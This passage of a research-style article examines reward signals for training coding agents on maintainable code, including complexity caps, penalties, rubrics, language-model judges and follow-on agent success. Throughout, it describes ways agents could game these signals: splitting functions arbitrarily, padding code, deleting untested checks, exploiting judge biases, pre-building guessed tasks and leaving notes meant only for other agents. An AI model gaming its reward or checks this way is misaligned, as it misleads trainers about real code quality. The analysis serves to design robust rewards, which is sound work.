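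An arbitrary split can still satisfy the cap, for example by dividing a function's 17 decisions into nine and eight. Chapados and colleagues found mostly sensible splits under a limit of 6, but their agents had read advice against arbitrary helpers, and no training had reinforced arbitrary splits.

The evidence doesn't favor a limit of 10 or any other number, and a limit that suits a settings page may be too strict for a parser. FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of mergeable code, sets limits for each task instead. The maintainers who write the tasks know roughly how much code each one needs, and they can restrict how many lines and files a patch changes and how much the code grows.

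### A score adjusted for code size

Longer functions usually have more branches, so a trainer might compare each function with others of the same length. The Shape of Code analysis of Java methods puts the expected complexity at 0.45 × lines^0.71. Dividing the actual complexity by this figure gives a score where 1 is typical and lower is simpler. Here are four made-up versions of one method:

| Version | Lines | V(G) | Expected V(G) | Score |
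|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 8 | 6.2 | 1.30 |
| With 40 pointless assignments added | 80 | 8 | 10.1 | 0.79 |
| With a three-line error check deleted | 37 | 7 | 5.8 | 1.20 |
| With a direct call replaced by an event bus | 40 | 8 | 6.2 | 1.30 |

Padding gives the best score of the four. Deleting the error check also improves the score, and the event bus leaves it unchanged even though the code is harder to trace.

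A trainer could stop the padding by calculating the expected complexity from the length of a reference solution. But that figure is the same for every attempt at the task, so dividing by it doesn't change how the attempts rank. They also need little adjustment for size, since they all do the same job. The adjusted score is more useful for comparing code from different tasks, such as checking whether a model's functions become unusually complex for their length as training goes on.

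### Penalties for making code worse

Another option is to penalize only an increase:

penalty = max(0, V(G) after − V(G) before)

Suppose a fix adds two branches to a function that already has a complexity of 40. A cap of 10 would deduct 32 points, 30 of them for complexity that was there before the fix. This penalty counts only the increase, so it deducts 2. It also gives no reward for reducing the 40 to 20, so the agent has no reason to refactor code unrelated to the task.

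All attempts start from the same code, so subtracting the old complexity doesn't change how attempts in a group compare. The cutoff at zero matters because it removes the reward for reducing complexity below its starting value.

The penalty applies equally to branches a new feature needs and to unnecessary ones. An agent can avoid it by putting the new branches in a new function, which has no earlier score, so new functions need a cap as well. The agent can also offset a new check by deleting an old one that no test covers.

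Pan and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether added complexity matters. For code that passed all earlier tests, they compared the cognitive complexity of each agent's change with that of the developers' change for the same task. They then checked how well an agent did on the next task when it started from each version.

In 53 cases, the agent solved the next task only when it started from the agent-written version. The odds of this outcome were about 0.4 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in that version's relative complexity. In 36 cases, the agent solved the task only when it started from the developers' version. Complexity did not predict these cases, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 0.1 to 5. The first result fits the idea behind the penalty, though it is one of 24 associations the study tested.

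### Metrics kept out of the reward

A metric outside the reward can help detect gaming. A trainer who rewards staying under a complexity cap could also track the number of decision points, total code size, duplicated lines and arguments per function. If more functions meet the cap while argument lists get longer, the agent is probably splitting functions in bad places. Hagatulah and colleagues' Java results had this pattern. These checks add almost no work because the analyzer is already reading the code.

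The trainer should first find out whether the checks work. For FrontierCode, Cognition asks each task's author to cut corners on purpose and see whether a flawed solution can still pass, and its coding agent, Devin, looks for more shortcuts. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to expose criteria that are too strict. A trainer could test held-out metrics the same way, using arbitrary splits, padding and hidden links alongside legitimate uses of the same edits.

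A held-out metric becomes less independent if the trainer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of the model. This favors the metric less strongly than rewarding it would, but the chosen version will increasingly be one that happens to do well on it. Reserving at least one measure for the final evaluation avoids the problem.

### What more direct signals cost

Suppose a trainer has 1,000 tasks and wants to score eight attempts at each.

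| Signal | Work needed to score 8,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Code metrics | 8,000 runs of a static analyzer |
| Learned reward model | 8,000 model calls |
| Rubrics written by maintainers | 40,000 hours of expert work in advance, then automated grading |
| Direct review by maintainers | 8,000 reviews |
| Later changes by a fresh agent | 32,000 agent runs, at four per attempt |

The rubric figure, based on FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, comes to about twenty years of full-time work. The trainer can reuse a rubric as the model improves, but every new attempt needs a new human review. For comparison, METR's whole study had 296 reviews of AI-written patches.

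### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Maintainers notice problems that none of the classic metrics measure. One FrontierCode task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. This solution fails the maintainer's rubric. The program prints the same text either way, and the solution adds no branches, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of those warnings will go there.

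A merge decision is still a prediction, because the maintainer makes it before anyone has tried to extend the code. It is also noisy: in METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that projects had already merged. With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Yet the maintainers rated human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so much of the disagreement seems to be about final details. A trainer might therefore get a steadier signal from that rating than from a yes-or-no decision.

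FrontierCode turns the maintainer's judgment into a list of criteria. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October, with 43% more blocking criteria. Some of them test whether the agent is thorough, for example whether it also fixes the same bug in similar code that the request didn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

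In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged versions, so a model trained to imitate merged code would also learn some of that code's faults.

A rubric would have two weaknesses as a reward. A language model grades the code-quality criteria, so an agent could learn to exploit that model's biases. And once an agent has been trained on these tasks, they can no longer serve as a held-out test for it.

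Cognition's own coding model suggests that a trainer can improve mergeability without adding a code metric. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the model's reward as

R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how much cost matters. Cognition also used earlier versions of SWE-2 to help make the programs that judge success stricter. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3, the model it was trained from, on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on FrontierCode 2.0. We can't tell how much of this came from the stricter checks, because Cognition also tripled the number of training environments.

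### Language models as judges

A language model can rate a patch for readability without a maintainer writing a rubric for each task. The best-known bias in such ratings is a preference for length. Kadam's review cites evidence of this bias, and evidence that when researchers trained chatbots on human preferences, much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. It also cites a bias in GRPO that makes outputs longer, especially incorrect ones. None of that work measured code quality directly.

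Analyzer penalties can have the opposite bias, so tracking code size outside the reward would help with both kinds of signal.

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, describe other weaknesses. Judges that write out their scores as text often give ratings too coarse to separate similar programs. Models that compare two programs at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which makes a ranking impossible. A scalar reward model avoids this by giving each program a single number, r. Training adjusts these numbers so that, for a pair of programs,

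probability that A is better = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model gives A a 73% chance of being better.

Paul and colleagues trained such models on more than 350,000 pairs, many of which show code before and after a GitHub change. The pairs cover five criteria, one of which is readability and maintainability, and a prompt can specify which criterion to apply. The table shows how often models of different sizes picked the better program. Each adversarial pair has a correct and an incorrect program, altered with tricks for fooling judges.

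| Model size (billions of parameters) | Readability and maintainability pairs | Adversarial pairs, Python |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 78.8% | 53.1% |
| 1.7 | 80.1% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| 14 | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| 32 | 87.6% | 83.0% |

The best existing reward model in the comparison got 75.5% of the readability pairs right. Without any prompts specifying the criterion, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 86.1% to 82.1%.

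The smallest model did well on ordinary readability pairs but hardly better than guessing on the adversarial ones. The two tests measure different qualities, but the gap suggests that accuracy on ordinary code may be a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work as a training target. Even the largest model chose wrongly on about one in six adversarial pairs.

The readability result is also narrower than its name suggests. About 91% of the 1,499 test pairs come from changes that improved code style, and only 128 come from fixes for maintainability problems confirmed by an analyzer. The pairs from GitHub changes each involve a single file, so they contain little information about coupling across a program. The models have learned to recognize the kinds of cleanup developers merge, which may or may not make later work easier.

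A gate on correctness works for judges too, as in Posterior-GRPO, a method that Masud and colleagues describe.

### How well the next agent does

The most direct signal is whether someone can build on the code. A trainer could measure it like this:

1. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and the trainer discards those that fail the tests.
2. A fresh agent, with no memory of the first one's work, attempts a follow-on task on each remaining version.
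3. Hidden tests determine whether it succeeds, and the trainer records how many tokens it used.
4. The trainer repeats the second and third steps several times and rewards each original attempt according to the average result.

The reward could again be S − λC, with S and C now taken from the later agent's work. Every version gets the same follow-on task, so its difficulty affects them all equally.

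The main problem is noise. Suppose the later agent succeeds about half the time, and one version of the code gives it a 10 percentage point higher chance of success than another. With one run per version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 71 points, seven times the real effect. Reducing that to 5 points takes 200 runs per version. Training averages over many tasks, so it doesn't need this precision on each one, but learning from such a noisy signal would be slow.

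Token counts might be a more precise measure than success or failure, and agents used fewer tokens on cleaner code in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment. But in Pan and colleagues' study, when agents solved a task whether they started from the developers' code or their own earlier code, the median difference in tokens was only about 3%. In that study, the starting code had more effect on whether agents succeeded than on how much work a success took.

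The harm from a change may also appear only several tasks later. In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer had defined the missing names once for the whole module, but the agent rewrote only the lines that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. On the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because newer code relied on the missing names. A reward based on one follow-on task would have scored the two versions equally. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, though, since the newer code was written for the developer's version.

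Longer sequences would catch more of these failures, but they require more agent runs. Even with a single follow-on task, running it four times for each of eight attempts raises the total from 8 agent runs to 40.

An agent could also game this signal by guessing the next task and building it in advance. In Pan and colleagues' study, where nothing rewarded this, earlier changes had already completed the next task in 10 of the 647 cases where the inherited code passed all earlier tests. A reward might make this more common, and wrong guesses could leave unused features in the code. The agent might also leave notes that help the next agent but not a human. Taking follow-on tasks from real project histories and using different models as the later agent would make both tricks less reliable.

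A limited search turned up no 2026 work that trains a model on the success or cost of a fresh agent's later changes. The closest was *WEAVE* (2026), which builds training tasks from the history of real code and uses the reward

R = λ₁ × share of functional tests passed + λ₂ × graph credit + λ₃ × task fully solved − λ₄ × regressions

Graph credit rewards partial progress that respects the dependencies between parts of a task, and regressions are failures in tests that passed before. All four terms come from running tests on the agent's own patch, which takes much less compute than running later agents to build on the code. The last term, regressions, addresses the problem that Pan and colleagues found most harmful. Once agents inherited code that failed earlier tests, they finished the next task with all tests passing only 1.9% of the time.
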